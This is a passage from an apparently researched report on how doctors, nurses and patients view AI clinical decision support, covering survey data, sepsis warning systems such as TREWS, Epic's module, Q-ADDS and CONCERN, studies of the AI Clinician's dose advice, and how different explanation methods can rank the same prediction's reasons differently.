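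Legal responsibility also matters to doctors. The AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust and the likelihood of adoption. Clear liability rules ranked highest, with 31% putting them first. Monitoring of products already in use ranked second, and rules on telling patients about AI ranked last. In the 2024 wave, 82% said it was important that they not be liable for AI models' errors, and 79% said it was important that a physician oversee the implementation.

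Many doctors want to make the decision without answering for the software's part in it, but these wishes conflict. Suppose an AI summary omits a penicillin allergy and the doctor prescribes penicillin. She made the decision, so on a strict view she is responsible. She could have avoided the mistake by reading the whole chart, but then the summary would have saved her no time. If the law holds her responsible anyway, she has good reason to check everything or avoid the tool, but if it shifts the blame to the maker, she has less reason to check, and over-reliance may become more common. Clear rules would reduce doctors' uncertainty about their liability but would not remove this trade-off.

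Doctors also want a say in which tools they get. In 2026, 55% wanted their practice to consult them about adopting AI, and 30% wanted to be responsible for it themselves. But in 2024, 65% said they had no direct influence on technology decisions in their practice, up from 52% a year earlier. About three-quarters considered it very or extremely important to be able to opt in or out of new AI tools. Surveys of single features tend not to cover this form of control over decision support. A doctor who cannot turn a tool off has to deal with its advice, even if she is free to reject any of it.

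### What patients accept

In a Gallup poll from November 2026, over half of American adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions, provided that a clinician can review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). This suggests that patients are more relaxed about AI decisions than the profession expects.

News reports differ on what Gallup compared. Vaidya writes that patients are more open to AI than healthcare providers assume, which compares patients' views with providers' guesses about them. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that patients are more comfortable than doctors are themselves. One finding does not imply the other, because a doctor could be comfortable with AI and still underestimate patients' comfort.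 Vaidya's version is probably closer, because the web address of Gallup's own report contains the words "providers underestimate patient comfort". If so, the poll shows that providers misjudge their patients' views, and is weaker evidence that doctors are more reluctant than patients.

The condition in Gallup's finding, that a clinician could step in, matters a lot. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted in June 2026 using a panel that represents the US adult population. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% were comfortable. Pew's minority is compatible with Gallup's majority because Gallup's respondents were assured that a clinician could step in. Pew's respondents were also more open to AI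 when a human reviews its work.

A right to override is a fairly weak safeguard, however, because doctors would still have it with software that acts unless they cancel. Patients who accept Gallup's condition probably picture a doctor who reads each recommendation and thinks about it. But a hospital could meet the condition by giving a cancel button to a doctor who has 40 other patients and little time to consider each recommendation.

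It is also unclear whether patients are becoming more comfortable with AI. Vaidya reports that they are, but in a national poll of 1,007 adults for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. In that poll, 51% also said they had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a medical professional. Patients, like doctors, may ask for human oversight in surveys but use AI without it when that is convenient.

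### Hospital nurses in the Netherlands

The AMA surveys only physicians, and its list of tasks reflects their work. Nurses spend more of their time monitoring patients, deciding whom to see first and planning care. In *Understanding the Role of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Hospital Nurses* (2025), Berkhout, Smit and colleagues note that research on clinical decision support has concentrated on physicians, and they investigate what helps and hinders nurses.

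The researchers invited 25 nurses and interviewed 22 of them face to face at the nurses' hospitals between September and December 2022. Nine worked in general hospitals, 12 in larger teaching hospitals with specialised care, and one in a university hospital. Their experience ranged from 18 months to 38 years. Some were still in training, and others were nurse information officers, who work on a hospital's digital systems. Some nurses regularly used decision support tools such as risk scores. Others knew little more than the term "decision support", or had encountered it only through a digital protocol or a project to introduce such tools.

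Two researchers independently labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into 26 factors. Eleven encouraged nurses to use decision support, such as its ability to clarify a situation or help prevent problems. Seven discouraged it, including poor design, limited digital skills and alarm fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to alarms because there are so many. The other eight, including training and workload, could encourage or discourage use. A tool can add to a nurse's workload or save time, depending on how well it fits the job.

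Berkhout and colleagues also looked for conflicts between things that nurses value. One was between standard procedures and professional autonomy, because a protocol can make care more consistent but leave a nurse less room to act on what she sees in a particular patient. Another was between better decision support and more administrative work, because a tool that calculates a risk score may need someone to enter the observations. American doctors are attracted to AI mainly because it takes paperwork away, but decision support could give these nurses more of it. "Handing over a task" may therefore be a misleading description of what happens on a ward, since a nurse can keep the old task and gain a new one.

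Monitoring also raises a question that the AMA's list does not, which is who decides whether an alarm needs attention. Berkhout and colleagues mention software in neonatal intensive care that separates alarms that matter from those set off by a loose cable. Such a filter supports the nurse if it only labels alarms, but if it silences some, the nurse no longer decides whether to check them. Nurses overwhelmed by false alarms have good reason to welcome this, and they might not think of it as giving up a decision. If the filter wrongly silences an alarm, the result is an error of omission.

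The researchers heard no new themes after about 18 interviews, which suggests that they had covered most of the views held by nurses like these, but the interviews don't show how common each view is. They chose participants partly for convenience, and concede that the interviewers' backgrounds in nursing and health informatics may have influenced the questions. The published sample questions cover advantages, barriers and the hospital's support, but not which decisions nurses would leave to software. The interviews took place before hospitals had much experience with LLMs, so a nurse today might worry less about typing and more about whether a generated note is true.

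### Why a clinician might keep a task

A doctor might refuse to hand over a diagnosis because she doubts that the software is good enough, because she would be blamed for its mistakes, or because she thinks diagnosis is a doctor's job. This last reason is about professional identity, a person's sense of what makes them a doctor or a nurse. The reasons overlap in practice, but they lead to different predictions. Good trials should remove doubts about the software, while concerns about blame will require changes in the law or in insurance. A doctor whose reason is identity may keep the task even when a system is demonstrably more accurate and somebody else would be liable for its errors.

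The AMA's results clearly support the first two. Doctors put validation near the top of their conditions, and in 2024, 81% said it was important that a tool be proven at least as good as traditional care. Liability was their top regulatory priority. The evidence on identity is less direct because the AMA did not publish a question about it. Identity would help explain why doctors want a role in choosing the tools and why they favour AI for notes, since few people enter medicine to write them. It would also fit the tension over autonomy among the Dutch nurses, who could feel that even an accurate protocol intruded on their judgement.

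Each of these observations has a simpler explanation, though. Notes are a safer place to start because a doctor can correct them before anyone acts on them. Doctors may want to choose their tools because they have had to work with bad ones. A nurse who resists a protocol may know something about her patient that the protocol leaves out, in which case her autonomy protects the patient as well as her standing. Also, 70% of doctors see relief in offloading or replacing some clinical tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors guard all clinical work as part of their identity. If identity matters, doctors probably tie it to particular tasks.

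Researchers could separate these motives by describing a system that is more accurate than the respondent and whose maker is liable for its errors, then asking for each task whether the respondent would still want to do it personally. If respondents believed the description, concerns about accuracy and liability could not explain a refusal.

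## Sepsis and deterioration warnings on hospital wards

Nurses and doctors who work with sepsis warning systems can judge them from experience, including their false alarms. Researchers have interviewed users of four such systems in the United States and Australia. Most users gave the software a supporting role, but some welcomed it as an extra check and others ignored it completely.

### From vital signs to an alert

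Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects about 48.9 million people a year worldwide and kills about 11 million, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2024). A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, which checks the blood for microbes, takes at least eight hours. Waiting for certainty is dangerous because survival falls by up to 8% for each hour of delay, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota.

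The simplest warning systems use fixed thresholds. One American hospital's alert appeared when a patient showed at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever and a fast heart rate, plus one sign of a failing organ. The 71-year-old woman recovering from bowel surgery could trigger it without an infection.

Other systems add up a score. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System (Q-ADDS), which two Brisbane hospitals use. It converts a single set of observations, including breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness, into a score from 0 to 8 or more. One very abnormal reading or several mildly abnormal ones can raise the score to an alert level. Q-ADDS warns of deterioration from any cause, so a high score could mean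 sepsis, bleeding or a blood clot in the lung.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, is a model trained on five years of records from three hospitals to identify combinations of vital signs, laboratory results and medical history that precede sepsis. It recalculates each patient's risk as new data arrive, allowing for other illnesses that can look like sepsis, and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more patients with sepsis but also produce more false alarms.

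### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a hospital runs a warning model on 1,000 patients, of whom 30 have sepsis. These numbers are invented but within the range of real systems.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alert | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Among 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have sepsis, the model catches 24 (80%) and wrongly flags 97 of the others (10%). Only 24 of its 121 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of about 20%. False alarms outnumber correct ones because so few patients have sepsis. In a department where 100 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same model would catch 80 and wrongly flag 90, so 47% of its alerts would be correct. Staff in different parts of a hospital can therefore reach different but correct views of how accurate the same tool is.

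An alert that is correct 20% of the time is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance that a patient has sepsis from 3% to 20%. That is a good reason to examine the patient, but a weak reason to start antibiotics without an examination.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report on two years of TREWS use at five hospitals. The system screened 469,419 hospital visits, flagged 31,591 of them and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. When researchers later classified the patients from their records, only about 25% of those flagged had sepsis. The gap illustrates how experts can disagree about who has sepsis, even in hindsight.

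### Working with TREWS

Henry and her co-authors interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital between October 2018 and April 2019. All had used TREWS for at least six months. TREWS had replaced a pop-up alert that used fixed thresholds. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting doctors to repeat a blood test even after they had ruled out sepsis.

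TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name in the record system without interrupting staff. A nurse can check the patient first and pass the alert on. A doctor or other prescriber opens a page that lists the measurements behind the alert, with the most influential ones starred. They then confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until they know more, and can order treatment from the same page. Across the five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 73% of alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. For most earlier systems, the figure was between 6% and 45%.

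The physicians said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but did not sway them, and that they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with it. An alert that makes a doctor consider sepsis has already influenced her, but the software still has only a supporting role because she makes the decision. Emergency department staff also used TREWS to help choose whom to see next, and a nurse described getting flagged patients in front of a doctor a little sooner.

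Most of the clinicians did not know how TREWS differed from the old alert. Some wrongly believed it also checked whether readings had crossed set limits. None fully understood the model, and they did not expect understanding its logic in a particular case to change their decision. They trusted it because they had watched it work on different kinds of patients, because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they knew how its developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the test population "looks like the patients that I'm treating". Staff could also question the developers and have the alerts adjusted to their department.

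Teach and Shortliffe's doctors, by contrast, had put explanation above everything else. One likely reason for the difference is that TREWS users could check an alert by examining the patient. At the clinicians' request, the developers had set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so there was usually a problem to find. Treatment advice is harder to check this way, and intensive care staff have asked for more detailed reasons for it.

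Several of the physicians and nurses feared that colleagues would rely on the tool instead of thinking for themselves and lose clinical skills, and one said they had "seen it happen". Others feared that regulators would use such systems to enforce standard treatment even when the doctor disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment.

The interviewees had kept using one system at one hospital, and none of the seven nurses worked on a general ward. Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS, is among the authors' affiliations. The interviews are good evidence that users can come to support a sepsis warning system, but not that this happens with most such systems.

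### What happened to TREWS patients

For patients with sepsis, the median time from a TREWS alert to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or did not evaluate it in time. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, also credits TREWS with fewer deaths from sepsis and shorter organ failure in a study at several hospitals.

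Neither result comes from a randomised trial. Doctors probably confirm alerts fastest when sepsis is obvious, and they would treat those patients sooner anyway. The researchers adjusted the antibiotic figure for symptoms and severity of illness, but could not adjust for everything a doctor notices at the bedside. TREWS may well speed up treatment, though by less than 1.85 hours.

In April 2026 the FDA cleared the commercial version, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, which is a lower standard than proving that it saves lives (FDA, 2026). The regulation for such devices gives them a supporting role. They are for "adjunctive use" and must not be the sole factor in deciding whether a patient has sepsis (reproduced in Innolitics, 2026). According to CIDRAP, the company says its device is the first AI-based one with FDA clearance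 to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. Earlier warnings could save more lives, but they also leave staff with less evidence to check them against.

### Alert fatigue

Sepsis warnings also cause alert fatigue, as alarms did among the Dutch nurses. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used the sepsis module of Epic, a widely used medical record system. All six had come to ignore its score. They complained of false alarms, and an emergency physician said doctors who relied on the module would be three to four hours behind. Sometimes the alert arrived after staff had recorded the diagnosis and begun ordering antibiotics. The same physician said emergency doctors already face more than 20 interruptions an hour, so inaccurate alerts become "noise in the background".

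According to the October 2026 commentary, the alerts came late because Epic's model had largely learned to detect that doctors were already worried. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but this fell to 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before they ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to measure how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, in which case guessing would score 50%. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

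An alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics for sepsis counts as correct when positive predictive value is calculated, but it only adds to the staff's work.

Repeated alerts also wear staff down. The larger of the two Brisbane hospitals had about 150,000 deterioration alerts in 2019, or more than 400 a day. Some came from readings that were abnormal but expected, such as constantly low blood pressure in a patient with stable heart failure. A junior doctor told Blythe and colleagues about night-time calls for a patient whose systolic pressure was normally 95 and had dropped to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. Some clinicians wanted more freedom to adjust their response to such patients. Three doctors warned against changing the criteria for emergency calls just because alerts kept repeating, since patients at risk should stay under frequent observation. Both views have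 merit, since some alerts reflect a patient's usual condition, but that patient can still get worse.

Letting staff choose when to see advice would reduce interruptions. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Ten of the 11 preferred a mock alert they could opt into. However, that alert suggested a different intravenous fluid for a patient the clinician was already treating. An opt-in sepsis warning would be useless for a patient nobody was worried about, because nobody would think to ask for it. The TREWS icon is a reasonable compromise, since staff can see it without having to stop and respond.

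Zhang's team built a prototype, SepsisLab, to make the advice more useful. It predicts a patient's sepsis risk over the next four hours, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and suggests the laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. This helps a doctor investigate rather than giving her a competing diagnosis, which is close to what Sokol and colleagues recommend. Six clinicians reacted well to the prototype, but it was not tested during a busy shift.

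The commentary describes clinicians' help in designing TREWS as a major reason that it succeeded and Epic's module failed, but acknowledges that the systems also differ in their training data, in what they predict and in the support hospitals gave them. Epic's users also had to respond to every alert, which would make even a fairly accurate system annoying.

### When the score and the clinician disagree

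In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz (2022) interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system in Massachusetts. They had worked with CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from nurses' records, for one to six months. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take vital signs more often and write more comments, sometimes before the readings look alarming. CONCERN uses these patterns to show a green, yellow or red circle beside each patient's name.

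The clinicians judged CONCERN mainly by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when it agreed with them and less when it didn't, for instance when a nurse was concerned about a patient whose circle was green. None of them asked for a measure of the system's accuracy, but when the interviewer suggested one, they said it would help.

The trouble with this test is that a warning is most useful when it differs from what staff already think. In the invented hospital, staff might already have suspected sepsis in 18 of the 24 alerted patients who had it and in 21 of the 97 who did not. The other 82 of the 121 alerts would then surprise them, and only six of those, or 7%, would be correct. A doctor who dismissed every surprising alert would be right 93% of the time but would miss the six patients who stood to gain most from the software.

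So it is reasonable for clinicians to distrust a surprising alert, but they should check it before dismissing it. Some of Schwartz's interviewees already treated the score as one piece of information among many, and an unexpected yellow or red as a reason to open the chart or visit the patient. A false alarm did little to reduce their trust because checking it took only a few minutes. This approach works if surprising alerts are rare, but much less well at 400 alerts a day.

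TREWS users sometimes rejected alerts that were probably right. Among patients whose records later pointed to sepsis, clinicians did not confirm 29% of the alerts they evaluated, and they were more likely to dismiss an alert when key symptoms were missing. Some of these patients may not have had sepsis yet, but in other cases clinicians probably relied on the system too little. Henry and colleagues asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared. The clinicians mentioned clinical trials and having dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. Hospitals could routinely tell staff about such cases, along with the false alarms.

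A nurse's agreement with CONCERN is an especially poor test of its accuracy, because its predictions are based partly on her own behaviour. If she is worried and checks the patient every half hour, those checks may turn the circle red. Some nurses also said they had changed, or would change, how they documented care so that the score reflected their view of the patient. This would make the score match their view more often without making it more accurate. A doctor who has not seen the patient, however, could learn from the score that the nurse is worried.

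CONCERN has better evidence of benefit than TREWS. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, describes a trial with about 60,000 admissions in which researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* gives a 35.6% lower risk of death, a somewhat smaller reduction than the raw rates imply, presumably because of statistical adjustment. The tool reduced deaths even though its users had doubts about it and often understood it poorly, so their trust was a weak guide to its value.

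Trust also depends on how ill the patient is. In the Emory survey, 75% of clinicians trusted AI for stable ward patients, 47% for deteriorating ones and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Darla and colleagues interpret this to mean that clinicians believe sicker patients need more human judgement. But the survey asked about AI in general, and 61% of respondents had never used it in clinical practice, so they may have imagined different tools for different patients.

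### When a score becomes a rule

Q-ADDS only gives a warning, but the Brisbane hospitals attach a compulsory response to each level of the score. At some levels the nurse must observe the patient more often, at higher levels notify a doctor, and at the top level call the medical emergency team. The score therefore largely determines when the nurse has to call, though the doctor still chooses the treatment.

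Nurses may call the emergency team whenever they are worried, even if the patient's score is below the threshold. Waiting for the score to reach the threshold despite a worrying sign is an error of omission. Senior nurses told Blythe's team that some of their staff acted as if they could call only once the score reached the threshold. One described patients with a very fast heart rate whose score stayed below it, and said she often had to remind staff that they could call anyway.

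All the experienced nurses in the study, and some of the doctors, feared that nurses who used scores were learning to react instead of think. They wanted staff to ask why a reading had changed. A patient with low oxygen might be seriously ill, or might just need to sit up and have the mask fitted properly. A nurse educator had also seen colleagues fixate on sepsis and overlook a more obvious problem after a warning that named sepsis. Blythe and colleagues therefore recommend that software not suggest a diagnosis before someone has examined the patient. A sepsis alert can hardly avoid suggesting one. A general score like Q-ADDS can, but it gives staff less direction.

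Rules also give a new nurse on a night shift a clear reason to call for help, and many clinicians said that scores were most useful early in their careers. But new staff also have the most to lose if the score replaces their own assessment. Blythe's team says that automatic monitoring could instead free staff to think about harder problems, but that researchers have hardly studied this possibility.

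In the Emory survey, 79% of clinicians agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. In the interviews, people mostly described over-reliance in others. The senior nurses talked about their staff, and the TREWS users talked about colleagues. The AMA similarly found that doctors worried more about their colleagues' skills than their own. The Brisbane accounts are more specific than a general worry, but they come from a few senior nurses and don't show how often staff wait for the score.

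### Who gets the alert and who can act

Nurses and doctors have different powers, so the same alert gives them different work.

| System | Who sees it | What a nurse does | What a doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Both | Checks the patient and can pass the alert on | Confirms, dismisses or pauses it, and orders treatment |
| Epic's sepsis module | Both | Acknowledges the alert, for example by noting that she has told a doctor | Decides on diagnosis and treatment |
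| Q-ADDS | Mainly the nurse | Examines the patient, notifies a doctor at set levels, and can call the emergency team | Reviews the patient if necessary, changes the care plan, and can call the emergency team |
| CONCERN | Both | Has no set task | Has no set task |

With Q-ADDS and Epic's module, a nurse has to respond to the alert but usually cannot order the treatment. When an alarm is false, she may still have to examine the patient, phone the doctor and write a note in the record, while the doctor spends time answering the call. This may be why the two professions in Brisbane wanted different things from a score. Doctors wanted the probability of a specific event, such as respiratory failure, to help them decide what to do, while nurses were more interested in how they should respond to each score. At Mass General Brigham, nurses and prescribers had largely similar views, but only the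 nurses worried about whether they were documenting "correctly" for the software.

A ward nurse often has to persuade a doctor who is somewhere else, whereas a trauma team works at one bedside. A score could help her. Imagining a future case, one nurse told Schwartz that she could point to a red circle as evidence that a patient needed intervention. Junior clinicians in Brisbane said scores gave them more support when they asked senior colleagues for help. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* makes a similar case for CONCERN, quoting a member of its team on "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

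Doctors may not need a score to take a nurse's concern seriously. Doctors in Brisbane said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the score, and a physician at Mass General Brigham liked CONCERN because it conveyed what nurses thought. But doctors may overestimate how readily they listen, and a junior nurse may not dare to phone at night without a score to back her up. None of these interview studies measured whether doctors came sooner.

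In the CONCERN trial, patients in units with the warning system had a 24.9% higher risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care, according to Columbia University, even though fewer of them died. Transfers may have risen because staff called for help earlier, but the figure does not show who made the call or whether seeing the system's coloured circle changed anyone's mind. A score can also make it harder for a worried nurse to persuade a doctor, if the doctor treats green as proof that the patient is fine.

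## What intensive care staff want explained

Treatment advice is harder to check than a sepsis alert, because nobody finds out how the same patient would have done on a different dose. Intensive care staff who were shown software that recommends doses asked for reasons and evidence, and many took only part of the advice. Later experiments suggest that doctors use the reasons less than their requests would imply.

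### How the AI Clinician chooses a treatment

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors respond with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can be fatal, and specialists disagree about the right balance for a given patient. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, a model designed to estimate that balance from the records of past patients.

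Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the model from the records of 18,143 intensive care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 groups of similar patients, based on vital signs and laboratory results. It then selects the treatment estimated to give that group the best chance of survival, taking into account the decisions likely to follow. There are 25 possible treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. This approach, called reinforcement learning, suits sepsis because survival depends on a series of doses rather than a single one.

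The quality of the advice is hard to measure, because the patients in the records received what their doctors chose. Researchers estimate it by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the model recommends. This estimate can be biased, and critics have pointed out that the model often departs from what doctors consider good care. Nobody had tested the model on live patients when Sivaraman's team showed it to clinicians.

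### Four versions of the screen

The team recruited 24 clinicians from one academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, who make treatment decisions of their own. There were no ordinary bedside nurses. Over a video call, each clinician thought aloud while deciding on fluid and vasopressors for four real patients from the records. Each patient came with a different version of the screen:

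1. The patient's data, with no AI advice.
2. The data and a recommendation in words.
3. The same, plus a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model grouped the patient.
4. The recommendation, plus a chart that compared five possible treatments by the model's score and showed how often doctors had chosen each one.

Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than with words alone. They also said the chart version increased their confidence more, by 1.08 points. The comparison of treatments seemed to help too, though less clearly.

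Their decisions hardly changed. They chose the model's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version of the advice they saw, compared with 33% when they saw none. With 24 decisions per version, that is a difference of two decisions. The researchers had also picked moments when the model disagreed with most doctors, so the figures don't show how often clinicians would agree with it in general.

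The explanations made the work feel harder, and clinicians rated cases about one point more difficult with the comparison of treatments than with no AI. One clinician had assumed that the model was using the pressure in a large vein near the heart, saw that the chart listed a kidney measurement instead, and tried to work out why. The extra effort could be useful if it makes a doctor consider an option she had overlooked, but it wastes time if she was never going to change her mind. Some of the differences in ratings may have come from practice or tiredness, because everyone saw the four versions in the same order.

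### Taking part of the advice

From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of using the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did | Decisions the AI did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of it or none of it | 6 of 9 |
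| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time | 0 of 6 |

The AI had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions. Seniority did not explain the differences, since both clinicians who always accepted something were senior doctors.

One clinician who negotiated agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours to see if it worked. Another was happy to leave the exact amount of fluid to the model once they agreed the patient needed some. The clinicians who negotiated rated the usefulness of the advice at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 among the others.

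This comes close to the supporting role that clinicians say they want. However, the model's survival estimate is for the whole treatment, so it no longer applies if a doctor gives the recommended fluid but postpones the vasopressor. The combination may be better or worse than either plan.

### What the charts left out

The chart of measurements showed how the model had grouped the patient, but not why it recommended a particular treatment for that group. One clinician asked why a low kidney measurement should lead to fluid instead of vasopressors, found no answer and rejected the advice. By comparison, MYCIN's WHY command at least printed the rule the program was using.

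The comparison of treatments came closer to answering such questions. It could also show that the model often gave several treatments nearly the same score, which a single recommendation hides. When the scores are that close, a doctor who prefers the second-ranked treatment has little reason to switch to the first.

Some of the model's suggested doses looked absurd. For one patient, it suggested 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which a clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Guidelines call for around 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. The dose was low because of how the model divides fluid into levels. Most four-hour periods in the records involved little fluid, so even the middle levels were small. Explaining this to the clinician would have been more useful than listing influential measurements.

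Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. One of them, a doctor, said that if the AI disagreed about fluid, they would raise the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help, and do an ultrasound scan. Examining the patient rather than the explanation seems sensible, because the scan would provide information that neither the doctor nor the model had.

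Several clinicians said their trust would depend mostly on evidence they had read before using the tool, such as a randomised trial. One suggested testing instead whether the model matched the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time. A model that passed would be easy to trust and could save work, but it would rarely improve on the clinician's decisions.

In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol, mostly about when a patient is ready to leave the unit. Participants preferred to be shown "options available to you" rather than given an instruction, and one doctor wanted a list of factors that supported discharge instead of a verdict. Another doctor warned that someone who is given three options may never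 think of a fourth. The group also stressed that the data may not capture what staff can see from the end of the bed, such as a delirious patient who needs constant attention.

### What later experiments add

The main benefit of explanations in Sivaraman's study was that clinicians said they found them helpful. Later work by a team at Imperial College London that includes Komorowski gives reason to doubt such reports. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe exact doses for patients presented on a computer. The doctors saw no advice for some patients, colleagues' prescriptions for others, and an AI dose for the rest, with or without a chart of the measurements that influenced it.

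The AI's advice moved fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the explanatory chart and 85 with it, so the explanation had no measurable added effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did. Ratings of usefulness are therefore a poor substitute for observing what doctors do. Following advice more closely isn't always better, though, because a good explanation should sometimes persuade a doctor to reject it.

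The team then ran a study in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 38 doctors saw six patients and received AI dose recommendations that the researchers had invented, some of them dangerous. The doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. They said they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones if a machine had been about to give them.

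Nineteen of these doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that worked properly. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that the doctors looked more at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, but mostly at the recommendation. They did not look measurably more at the four explanations beside it, although one would expect a doctor to want reasons when the advice is unsafe. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference. How long a doctor looked at an explanation was also unrelated to how useful they said it was.

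The explanations in these experiments were charts and short fixed statements. A language model that can answer a doctor's follow-up questions, such as why a dose is so small, might do better, but it might also give a convincing but wrong answer.

### Two explanations for one alert

Even a doctor who reads every explanation faces the disagreement problem, in which two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Sivaraman and colleagues mention in a footnote that the choice of method can change the conclusions people draw. They kept the combination that gave the simplest and most clinically sensible charts. Charts chosen this way are easier to accept, but they may not be the ones that describe the model most faithfully.

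In this example with invented numbers, a model estimates that the 71-year-old woman recovering from bowel surgery has a 60% risk of getting worse. The model uses her breathing rate, blood pressure and heart rate, which are all now abnormal. If all three were normal, it would estimate her risk at 4%. One explanation method starts with normal readings and makes one abnormal at a time. Another starts with her actual readings and returns one to normal at a time.

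| Reading | Risk if only this one is abnormal | Rise from 4% | Risk if only this one is normal | Fall from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 24% | 20 points | 55% | 5 points |
| Blood pressure | 10% | 6 points | 30% | 30 points |
| Heart rate | 7% | 3 points | 40% | 20 points |

The first method gives breathing rate as the main reason, while the second puts blood pressure first and breathing rate last. Neither is wrong; they differ because the model reacts strongly to low blood pressure combined with a fast heart rate, and the first method never tests the two together. SHAP, the method behind the chart of measurements in the AI Clinician study, averages over every order in which the readings could become abnormal. It would produce a third ranking, with 23 points for blood pressure, 17 for breathing rate and 16 for heart rate.

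The table gives a doctor a reason to measure the blood pressure again, because the model's estimate should be 30% if the cuff has slipped and the reading is wrong. But it doesn't show that raising the woman's blood pressure with drugs would halve her risk, because the model has learned which patients get worse, not how treatment affects them. The table also doesn't show whether the 60% estimate is correct. All three methods describe the same model, so they could agree completely about a bad prediction, and disagreement between them isn't evidence that a prediction is wrong.

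In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger an early warning score alarm. In one scenario, the top factor from one explanation method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the three factors from the other method did. In a second scenario, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

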